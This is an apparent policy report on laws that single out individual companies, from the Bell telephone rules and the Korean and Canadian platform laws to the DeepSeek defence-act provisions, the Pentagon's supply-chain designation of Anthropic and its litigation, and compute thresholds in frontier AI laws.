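The phone company SBC tried a similar reorganisation in 1999 and failed. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires established local phone companies, and any "successor or assign" of one, to sell their retail services to rivals at wholesale prices so that the rivals can resell them. SBC, which had challenged the act's special provisions as a punishment, was buying Ameritech, another regional Bell company. One of the FCC's conditions for approving the merger was that the merged company offer high-speed internet lines through a separate subsidiary. If the subsidiary was separate enough from the phone companies, the FCC would presume that it was not their successor, so it would not have to sell to rivals at wholesale prices.

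A trade association of resellers sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in its favour in *Association of Communications Enterprises v. FCC* (2001). The judges did not believe that Congress would let a phone company "sideslip" its duties by moving a service into a wholly owned subsidiary. Congress had also barred the FCC from lifting these duties by forbearance until the companies had fully carried them out. The judges thought that treating the subsidiary as a newcomer would have the same effect as lifting them early.

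SBC owned all of its subsidiary, while ByteDance owns a fifth of the joint venture. That difference alone might justify different results, but the cases were also decided differently. The resellers were paying more because of the FCC's decision, so they could go to court, where the judges examined the agency's reading of "successor" for themselves. The device ban gives competitors no right that they could lose. When the Justice Department read "owned" narrowly, the government followed its own lawyers' reading.

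A legislature can reduce its dependence on judges by explicitly banning evasion. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars companies from splitting up their services to stay below its thresholds. It also bars gatekeepers from undermining their duties by contractual or technical means.

### Changing the fee in South Korea

Companies can also avoid a law without reorganising. South Korea and Canada each passed a law that fitted two companies, but a company targeted alone could have responded as Google, Apple and Meta did.

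In 2020 Google announced that it would extend its billing system, with a fee of up to 30%, from games to other digital goods in its app store. Korean developers protested. In August 2021 the National Assembly passed a law barring app stores from unfairly using their position to force a particular payment method on developers. Koreans often called it the anti-Google law, though it also covered Apple.

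Google soon let Korean developers offer another payment method alongside its own. It cut its fee on those payments by four percentage points, so a developer who had paid 30% would pay 26%. The developer also had to pay a card company or payment firm, which could use up the saving. Apple first said its rules already complied, then in 2022 allowed outside payment for a 26% fee. Few developers had a reason to switch. Google also began to remove apps that sent users to a website to pay, and Korean streaming and webcomic services raised prices in their Android apps.

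The companies say the fee covers distribution, security checks and developer tools as well as card processing, and that developers use these services however their customers pay. This is a fair reading of the law, which regulated who processes a payment but did not limit the store's fee. The opposing argument is that a fee can force developers to use the store's payment system as effectively as a rule can, if it makes every alternative pointless. The Korean regulator accepted this argument and in October 2023 proposed fines of 47.5 billion won for Google and 20.5 billion won for Apple, about $50 million together. More than a year later it had not made the fines final. They were small for companies of that size, and the delay was probably worth more to them.

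Apple tried nearly the same thing in the United States, with less success. A federal judge had ordered it to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying, and Apple responded by charging a 27% fee on purchases made through links to those other options. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. Because she had written the order and it bound only Apple, she could decide whether the fee defeated its purpose. The Korean regulator had to decide whether the fee fell under the wording of a law against forcing a payment method.

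### Giving up the product in Canada

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required large platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers whose work they made available. The government's regulations limited the law to platforms with worldwide revenue of at least C$1 billion a year and at least 20 million monthly users in Canada. Only Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, met the criteria.

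Starting in August 2023, Meta blocked Canadians from seeing or sharing links to news on Facebook and Instagram, whether the publisher was Canadian or foreign. When wildfires forced the evacuation of Yellowknife later that month, ministers asked the company to restore news links, but it refused. Meta had argued that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds and that publishers chose to post it there for free traffic.

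Google had also threatened to remove news, but news matters more to a search engine. In November 2023 Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year, and in return the regulator exempted it from the act's compulsory bargaining. That was well below the C$172 million that officials had estimated Google might owe under their draft rules.

Meta's withdrawal differs from the TikTok joint venture because nobody disputes that Meta stopped the activity that triggered the duty. Parliament had imposed the duty only on platforms that carried news, so Meta could comply by not carrying it. But the act's supporters wanted money for journalism, and Meta paid none. Small outlets that had relied on Facebook to reach readers lost much of their audience. Unlike a ban, a law meant to make a company pay for something fails if the company can do without it.

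Canada had some warning, because Facebook had blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, until the government softened a similar law. Meta later declined to renew the deals it had made with Australian publishers. In December 2024 the Australian government proposed charging large platforms whether or not they carry news, with a reduction for those that pay publishers. To escape the charge, a platform would have to leave the country or let its Australian revenue fall below A$250 million a year.

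## When do such laws go out of date?

A law written for one company can lose its purpose even if the company obeys it. Most of the special provisions that Congress wrote for the Bell telephone companies in 1996 had expired by the end of 2006, though they remain in the United States Code. A threshold in a 2021 Senate bill stopped fitting one of its main targets, the owner of Facebook, just three months after two senators introduced the bill.

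### How Congress planned the end of the Bell rules

Congress meant most of its restrictions on the Bell companies to be temporary, and it ended them in different ways:

- By date: the limits on electronic publishing and alarm monitoring had both ended by early 2001.
- By countdown: under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a Bell company had to run its long distance business through a separate affiliate for three years after it had opened its local market and won permission to enter that business. The FCC could extend the period.
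- By a regulator's finding: rules for bodies that set equipment standards would lapse once the FCC found commercially viable alternatives to them.

Congress set no end date for a few duties, including one that required a Bell company to fill a competitor's orders for local service as quickly as it filled its own.

The separate affiliate kept its own books, which made it easier to see whether the local monopoly was subsidising it. The countdown also gave each company a reason to open its local market quickly, because doing so would end the affiliate rule sooner.

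A Bell company had to apply state by state to offer long-distance service in its own region, and meet a fourteen-point checklist on access for competitors. The FCC's *BOC Authorization to Provide In-region, InterLATA Services Under Sections 271 and 272* lists every application. Ameritech withdrew the first, for Michigan, in early 1997, and the FCC refused the next five. The FCC first approved an application on 22 December 1999, from Bell Atlantic for New York. It refused none after that, because companies withdrew weak applications and filed them again.

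The last approval to sell long distance service went to Qwest in Arizona on 3 December 2003. By then the Bell companies could sell it in 48 states and the District of Columbia, according to the FCC's *Federal Communications Commission Authorizes Qwest to Provide Long Distance Service in Arizona* (2003). Competitors served about 20% of Arizona's lines at the time.

The countdown ran from the date of approval, regardless of how much competition had developed. In a statement published with the FCC's Arizona decision, commissioners warned that the law had "at best, only enabled" competition. They called the agency's monitoring lax because it did little more than collect performance data for a year after each approval. The FCC still let every countdown run out, the last on 3 December 2006.

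Even then, the companies kept their separate affiliates. Under FCC rules, a Bell company that closed its affiliate became a "dominant" long distance carrier, which had to accept price regulation and file its rates publicly. Congress had ended the affiliate requirement but not the FCC rule that depended on it. In August 2007 the FCC replaced this choice with lighter safeguards, such as quarterly reports on how quickly the companies served competitors.

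### What the names came to mean

The named companies were merging while the countdowns ran. Bell Atlantic had already absorbed NYNEX, another of the seven regional firms, when it merged with GTE on 30 June 2000 to form Verizon. SBC bought the regional firms Pacific Telesis, Ameritech and BellSouth. In 2005 it also bought AT&T, their former parent, and took its name. Verizon bought MCI, AT&T's main long distance rival, soon afterwards. By 2007 AT&T, Verizon and Qwest owned all twenty companies on Congress's list.

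The law still applied to the Bell companies after the mergers because it also covered their successors. But the mergers removed much of the reason for the law, because Congress had wanted to protect independent long distance companies from the Bells, and the Bells now owned the two largest. The names in the law also became hard to follow. The FCC's *Verizon Communications* lists Verizon Maryland and Verizon Delaware, which still appear in the statute as the Chesapeake and Potomac Telephone Company of Maryland and the Diamond State Telephone Company.

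The law also stopped applying to another company it named almost immediately. Congress barred Bell Communications Research, the Bells' shared laboratory, from making equipment while more than one of them owned it. The Bells sold it to a defence contractor in 1997. The laboratory was later renamed Telcordia, and since 2012 it has belonged to Ericsson, a Swedish maker of telecom equipment.

### Forbearance

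The rules that remained after 2006 had no expiry date, so the companies turned to forbearance, in which the FCC stops applying a rule. The FCC must do this if the rule is no longer needed to keep prices and practices fair or to protect consumers, and if dropping it would serve the public interest. But it could not forbear from the long distance checklist, or from the wholesale duties that SBC had tried to escape, until the companies had "fully implemented" them. In 2004 the FCC decided that the companies had fully implemented the checklist in each state where it had approved an application, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2006.

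USTelecom, the phone companies' trade association, asked for relief from all the remaining requirements. In 2015 the FCC dropped most of the checklist but kept a duty to share telephone poles. It also kept the rule on equal speed because USTelecom had supplied too little data about large business customers. In *Statement of Commissioner Mignon Clyburn*, Clyburn supported most of the order and called "Bell Operating Companies" a term with "little meaning these days".

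The FCC dropped both rules in *Petition of USTelecom for Forbearance Pursuant to 47 U.S.C. § 160(c)* (2019). Established phone companies had gone from serving 105.8 million traditional lines in 2009 to 39.3 million in 2017, as customers moved to internet calling and other providers. Nobody had filed a complaint under the checklist since 2002, and the FCC had never suspended an approval, though a lack of complaints can also mean that a rule is working. The pole duty duplicated another section of the act that covers every local phone company.

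### What is still on the books

In September 2025 the FCC voted to delete its regulations on the Bell companies, along with hundreds of other rules. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) says the main statutory sections behind them "govern expired events" and are under complete forbearance. The repeal took effect on 15 June 2026, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Finds No Significant Adverse Comments on Direct Final Rule* (2026).

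Only Congress can remove the statute itself, and it has not done so. The FCC's description is also slightly too broad. *FCC Considering Partial Grant of Regulatory Forbearance for Incumbent Carriers*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that the 2018 petition left out two clauses about how a Bell company treats its long distance affiliate. Those clauses hardly matter, because no company now has a reason to keep such an affiliate. Another section still requires each Bell company to choose equipment suppliers by an objective assessment of price and quality, with no end date. This rule probably has little effect, since none of the successors makes telephone equipment it could favour.

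The Bell provisions therefore have almost no effect today. But because Congress has not repealed them, a later commission could try to reverse the forbearance.

### Comsat

Congress wrote the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 around Comsat, a private corporation that did not yet exist. The act chartered Comsat to keep AT&T from dominating satellite communications as it dominated telephones, according to The Washington Times (2000). American companies came to use Intelsat, a satellite organisation that many governments owned jointly, through Comsat. The act also limited who could own Comsat's shares.

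AT&T lost its local monopolies in 1984, and private satellite operators later began to compete with Intelsat. The limits on owning Comsat stayed in force after both changes. When the defence company Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Comsat in 1998, it could acquire only 49%, and it spent about a year lobbying Congress to change the law.

Congress did so in the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), known as the ORBIT Act, and Lockheed completed the purchase that August. Lockheed planned to sell shares in its new telecom subsidiary within 18 months, but in December 2001 it announced that it was leaving the business.

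The ORBIT Act itself went out of date quickly. It required Intelsat and Inmarsat, another intergovernmental satellite operator, to become private companies and sell shares to the public, to reduce the stakes held by governments' representatives. By 2003 Intelsat had not yet held its share offering, and opponents cited the delay at the FCC to try to block its purchase of satellites from Loral, an American company. Inmarsat's owners wanted to sell to private equity investors, which might have reduced the old owners' stakes just as well but was not a public offering. Satellite Today's *Shark Attack in Space* (2003) complained that the Act, though a bad law, still applied unless it was amended or repealed.

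Congress amended the act that year and again later. Satellite Today (2005) reported the repeal of a restriction on dealings between Intelsat and New Skies, a company Intelsat had spun off. Congress has also repealed much of the 1962 act, but the U.S. Code's *Communications Satellite System* still defines "corporation" as the one Congress authorised, which is Comsat.

Congress wanted to reduce the governments' stakes, but the act required a particular transaction, a public share offering. If it had required only the reduction, Inmarsat's sale would have raised much less difficulty.

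### A threshold that lasted three months

In June 2021 members of the House introduced several antitrust bills for the largest online platforms. In November Senators Amy Klobuchar and Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version of one, the Platform Competition and Opportunity Act. It would have made a covered platform prove that a company it wanted to buy was not a competitor. Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp were the best-known examples of the kind of deal the sponsors wanted to prevent.

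The bill described in *Amy Klobuchar and Tom Cotton's Big Tech Anti-Monopoly Bill* (Soave, 2021) covered a platform only if it had enough users and belonged to a company with annual sales of $600 billion or "a market capitalization of greater than $600,000,000,000". The platform had to meet this test "as of the date of enactment", so a company below the threshold that day would be exempt for good, however large it later became.

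When the senators introduced the bill, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Meta (Facebook's owner) were above its threshold, while Walmart and Target were below it. Soave, an editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, pointed out that Target is based in Klobuchar's state and Walmart in Cotton's. The choice of number is weak evidence of favouritism, because Meta was worth about $950 billion and Walmart a little over $400 billion, so almost any figure between them would have produced the same list. The fixed date is more suspicious, because it would have protected both retailers permanently.

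On 3 February 2022 Meta's shares fell 26% after it reported the first decline in Facebook's daily users, and on 8 February its market value closed just under $600 billion. If the Senate bill, with its $600 billion threshold, had become law that week, Meta would have been exempt, although it still owned Instagram and WhatsApp and had about as many users as before. Its value fell below $250 billion that November and passed $1 trillion in early 2024. Walmart's annual sales, meanwhile, passed $600 billion in the year to January 2023.

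The House bills were less likely to go out of date. They adjusted the $600 billion threshold for inflation and also counted companies that had exceeded it at any time in the previous two years, so Meta would have stayed covered through most of 2022 and 2023.

The sponsors do not seem to have rewritten the Senate bill after Meta's fall. The most useful change had come two weeks earlier, in January, when a committee amended a related Senate bill on platforms that favour their own products. The committee added a test of a billion monthly users worldwide as an alternative to the bill's market-value threshold of $550 billion. Meta had well over a billion users, so it would meet the new test whatever its share price. Senators probably had TikTok in mind, since its owner was not publicly traded in the United States. None of these bills reached a floor vote before that Congress ended in January 2023.

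### Matching the remedy to the cause

These laws went out of date for different reasons. New technology made long distance calling part of ordinary phone service, which left the Bell provisions protecting a market that hardly existed. Comsat and the Bells' laboratory changed owners. Meta's share price fell, but its power over social networking stayed much the same.

Sunset clauses suit laws about technology because drafters know the technology will change but not how. The simplest version sets a fixed date, but a company can wait it out, and the law may expire while the problem remains. The Bell countdown was better designed because it began only after the company had done what Congress wanted. However, the safeguards ended three years later whether or not competitors had gained ground. The FCC could have extended them, but they would lapse if it did nothing. A stronger clause would require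 the regulator to publish a finding about competition before the rule ends.

Indexing, which adjusts a number automatically, solves a narrower problem. Adjusting the $600 billion threshold for consumer prices would not have kept Meta covered, since it would have raised the threshold slightly while Meta was dropping below it. Indexing also keeps a number current even if the reason for the number has gone. The FCC required financial reports from phone companies with revenue above $100 million, adjusted for inflation. By 2008 it had exempted every company above that threshold from the requirement, yet the threshold stayed in its rules until 2026. Averaging a company's value over a longer period, or counting users instead, would have helped more with Meta, but it would also keep a platform in real decline covered for longer.

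A regulator with discretion can deal with changes that no drafter foresaw, such as the merger of half the companies on a list, but it may be slow. The FCC removed the last significant Bell duties more than fifteen years after the final approval, and only because the regulated companies kept asking. In a statement published with the 2015 order, one commissioner complained that the FCC would stop enforcing a duty only where other rules did the same job or no competitor benefited from it.

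Discretion can also fail in the companies' favour. Under the 1996 act, a forbearance petition succeeds automatically if the FCC does not deny it within a year, according to an FCC notice. The agency can extend that deadline by 90 days. Verizon won relief this way for some of its business data services, on a petition it filed in December 2004. The relief removed even Verizon's basic duty to charge reasonable prices for those services. Its competitors still had that duty, and the FCC did not restore Verizon's until 2017.

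## Which AI laws have been written for a single developer?

Two provisions of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 name the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Congress does not seem to have named any other company in a statute because of its AI models. A California bill of 2025 would have applied only to OpenAI, but its sponsor replaced the text before it could pass. The executive branch took the harshest measures against a single AI developer when it acted against the American company Anthropic in 2026 without a new statute.

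### What Congress banned

Section 1532 of the act, signed on 18 December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense thirty days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a public database of AI laws, gives the two-part definition:

- "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek";
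- any AI developed by High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, by an entity "owned by, funded by, or supported by High Flyer", or by one in which High Flyer holds at least 20%.

Defence contractors may not use covered AI to perform a defence contract, though they may use it for other customers. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case, including for research, testing or "mission critical functions".

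Section 1532 also describes a wider class of companies, made up of AI companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies under those countries' unmitigated control, and companies on either of two existing government lists. The Secretary only had to "consider issuing" guidance against the ones that pose a security risk, and contractors must stop using their models only if he issues it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) overstates the section by describing it as a ban on AI from those countries. Like the TikTok law, section 1532 bans one company's products outright and lets an official decide whether to restrict others. Congress dropped the company names from the BIOSECURE provisions in the same defence act, so it evidently had no settled view on naming companies.

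Section 6604 gave the Director of National Intelligence sixty days to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

Both deadlines had passed by the middle of February 2026. The contractor ban needed no guidance to take effect, but the other duties depended on officials acting. In April the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might check how the Defense Department was implementing the act's technology provisions. If DeepSeek sued, it would probably lose, because the government would be acting as a customer, as it did with Kaspersky.

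### Renamed, copied and retrained models

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can download them and run or alter the model without DeepSeek's involvement. Kaspersky and TikTok did not pose this problem because each company controlled the software it supplied. The two sections handle this problem differently.

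| What an agency might use | Does section 1532 cover it? | Does section 6604 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot app | Yes | Yes |
| A later DeepSeek app under another name | Yes, because DeepSeek developed it | Probably, as a successor |
| An exact copy of a DeepSeek model on an American company's servers | Yes, for the same reason | Doubtful, since it may not be "the DeepSeek application" |
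| A DeepSeek model that another company has retrained | Unclear | Probably not |
| A model from another company that High Flyer funds | Yes | No, unless it succeeds the DeepSeek app |
| A model from an unrelated Chinese developer | Only if the Secretary issues guidance | No |

Whether a ban should cover an exact copy of the model depends on the danger Congress had in mind. A copy in an American data centre sends nothing to China, so there is little reason to include it in a ban meant to protect data. But the copy would still contain any hidden flaw or political slant that the model acquired in training. Section 1532 makes sense as a response to both risks, and section 6604 mainly as a response to the data risk.

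Retrained models are the hardest case. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Section 1532 covers a "successor" only if DeepSeek developed it, and it has no equivalent of the Kaspersky ban's phrase "in whole or in part". A vendor could also cite the Justice Department's reasoning that retraining TikTok's algorithm made the app no longer ByteDance's work. The government could answer that most of the vendor's model is still DeepSeek's work. The government has the better argument if the vendor made only light changes, but the statute doesn't indicate how much change would take a model outside the section.

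The High Flyer clause is much stricter than the 2022 device ban. If that ban had covered any app from a company "supported by" ByteDance, the government could hardly have cleared the new TikTok, which licenses ByteDance's algorithm. The 20% ownership test alone would not have covered the new TikTok, because ByteDance's stake is 19.9%.

### State bans on DeepSeek

Several states acted before Congress did. The governor of Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices at the end of January 2025, and the governors of New York and Virginia followed in February. Because these orders applied to the governors' own employees, they needed no vote and raised few legal questions. That spring, Kansas passed a statute that names DeepSeek and also covers AI platforms from countries the state considers a concern, including China. The Kansas law therefore covers new Chinese developers automatically, whereas the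 rule for Pentagon contractors covers them only after an official adds them.

### California's bill about OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the business but no longer control it. Assembly member Diane Papan then put forward AB 501, which would have blocked such conversions. The bill named no company, but it described a charity set up to develop AI, and no other sizeable organisation was attempting such a conversion.

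In April 2025 Papan amended AB 501 so that it dealt instead with liens on aircraft, which let a creditor such as a repairer hold a claim against a plane until its owner pays. The reason for the change is not public. Some supporters of the bill suspected pressure from OpenAI, which had an interest in stopping it, but this is unconfirmed. Another plausible explanation is that the bill seemed unnecessary, because California's attorney general already had power over charities' assets and was examining OpenAI's plan.

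That general power had some effect. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring in October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and the right to appoint its board, and OpenAI made commitments on safety to both states. Critics still thought the nonprofit had given up too much. AB 501 would have ruled out this kind of agreement, since it was written to stop the conversion altogether.

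Late in 2025, opponents of the restructuring proposed a California ballot measure that would have let a new state board review conversions that had already happened. It does not seem to have reached the November 2026 ballot. California's constitution forbids ballot measures that name "or identify" a private corporation to have any power or duty. That rule did not apply to AB 501, which was a bill in the legislature. Voters may therefore be unable to pass a law that describes a single company without naming it, even though the legislature could.

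### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions, keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Talks continued into February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said he would otherwise label the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

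Anthropic refused, and the government took three steps:

- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out.
- About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label in a post of his own. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".
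- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

One of the statutes lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive defence systems. Congress passed it after a 2010 Senate report on the risks of a global technology industry. The other statute is part of the 2018 law that Congress passed after the Kaspersky ban to deal with other risky suppliers. The Pentagon used it against an American company over contract terms.

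Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The courts reached opposite results.

### The ruling for Anthropic

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March. The Pentagon remained free to change AI suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She explained her reasons in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

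She found first that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", and the Pentagon's risk memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the danger. The government's other conduct did not suggest that it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a contract.

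Lin also found that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before it lost its federal business. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was the easiest issue to decide because the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

The designation failed because the older statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks rather than an open disagreement over contract terms. The government first claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. It later dropped that argument and did not rebut evidence that Anthropic has no access to models once the Pentagon has installed them. Its remaining concern was that a distrusted supplier might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests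 each new model before using it.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available but did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the intelligence under secretary, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on one claim because it had not shown that Trump lacked the power to order agencies to stop using its products. Trump's order was unlawful because of its motive and the lack of notice, so a president might lawfully issue a similar one for better reasons. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Lin made the injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay.

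### The ruling against it

The D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the other designation in April. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military buys AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority held that the label had "ample support" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

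The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, as AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* noted of their early rulings. The 2018 law refers to the risk that any person, not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that these words require no bad motive. He reasoned that to "manipulate" can mean to control something skilfully, so the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who work by deception.

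Henderson's objection is serious, although Katsas can point out that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. On the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a risk as soon as it is able and willing to enforce a licence term that the department considers unreasonable, and software licences contain many restrictions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns other contractors about this. CCIA, a technology trade group, is not neutral because it filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern applies to any company that sells the Pentagon software on standard terms.

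The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, while Lin found that the same officials had violated the First and Fifth Amendments in the same dispute. The two rulings therefore conflict on constitutional questions as well as on the wording of two statutes.

Lin's injunction blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the designation under the older law. The designation under the 2018 law remains, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

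### The June export controls

In June 2026 the government also ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to its most powerful models on national security grounds, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The suspension lasted more than two weeks. The Commerce Department lifted its export limits on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and access began to return the next day.

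The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026). Noble and McSherry wrote the piece while the models were still suspended.

This measure affected ordinary customers far more than the Pentagon's did, but it ended before a court was likely to rule on it. A challenge would also have been difficult because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the rules courts ordinarily use to review agencies, including the rule against arbitrary action that Lin applied to the Pentagon. Anthropic could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution.

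### Why a statute would face different tests

If Congress had passed Hegseth's post as a law, Anthropic would have lost some of its best arguments. Officials need authority from a statute or the Constitution, and the law would have supplied it. Agencies must also explain their decisions, and judges can compare the explanation with the record. That is how Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had written its reasons after Hegseth announced the result. Congress doesn't have to keep a record or give the company a hearing.

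Motive would also matter less in a challenge to a statute. Anthropic won its speech claim by showing that officials had acted because of what it said, and the government failed to prove its defense that it would have done the same anyway. Disney's argument about motive failed against Florida's legislature, and a similar one would probably fail against a statute on military purchasing, even if the sponsors had spoken as angrily as Hegseth.

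In exchange, Anthropic could challenge the law under the Bill of Attainder Clause, which courts apply to legislatures and generally not to the executive. Its chances of winning would depend on how much the law banned. A ban on the Pentagon buying Claude would resemble the Kaspersky ban, although Congress had evidence of a foreign government's influence over Kaspersky and would need some comparable risk here. A law barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic would be much harder to defend because it would cover sales unrelated to the military. A court could reasonably ask, as the Second Circuit did about Con Ed, what purpose the extra restrictions served except punishment.

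A narrow ban on one developer is probably safer from legal challenge as a statute than as an executive order, while a sweeping ban is vulnerable in either form. A statute would also last longer. The Commerce Department ended the June controls within a few weeks, but only Congress can repeal the DeepSeek provisions.

### Laws prompted by one company's conduct

Lawmakers have also responded to incidents at a single AI company with legislation that covers everyone. Around the start of 2026, people on X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. On 13 January the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or spread such images. The bill does not mention Grok, and the Senate had already passed an earlier version in 2024, so the incident affected the timing of the vote more than the content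 of the bill.

California's SB 243 of 2025 followed the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, including a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. The law requires all operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A law that applied only to Character.AI would have left out other companion services, including any that opened later.

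## Do AI laws based on size or computing power single out particular developers?

The state and EU laws on the most capable AI models name no company, and each covers several. They apply to any developer that crosses the threshold, so they are much harder to attack as targeted than a ban on one company's products. But the threshold may be in the wrong place. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less computing power than the minimum for a "frontier" model under California's law.

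### The thresholds

These laws set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A general-purpose model above the threshold is a "frontier model", and anyone who has trained or begun to train one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains.

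Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties under the law. Every frontier developer must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model and must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the office their risk assessments. A risk can count as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

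The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Amendments in 2026 replaced that test with definitions close to California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

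The EU's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that models above it meet the underlying test, which is whether their capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, points out that the Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, while California's law requires only a yearly review.

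California's threshold came from an earlier bill, SB 1047 of 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version that covered models above 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million, and models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a new state body would have set the threshold. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and has no way of covering smaller models.

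CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that computing power is a practical legal test because it is fairly easy to measure, correlates with what a model can do, and automatically exempts small developers, since large training runs are expensive. But nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended that threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

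### Which companies the laws cover

California has no official list of covered developers, but going by public estimates, SB 53 probably covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. New York's law will cover much the same group. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reported that independent analysts thought only a small number of models had passed 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covers more. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above it, from about a dozen developers, including Mistral in France.

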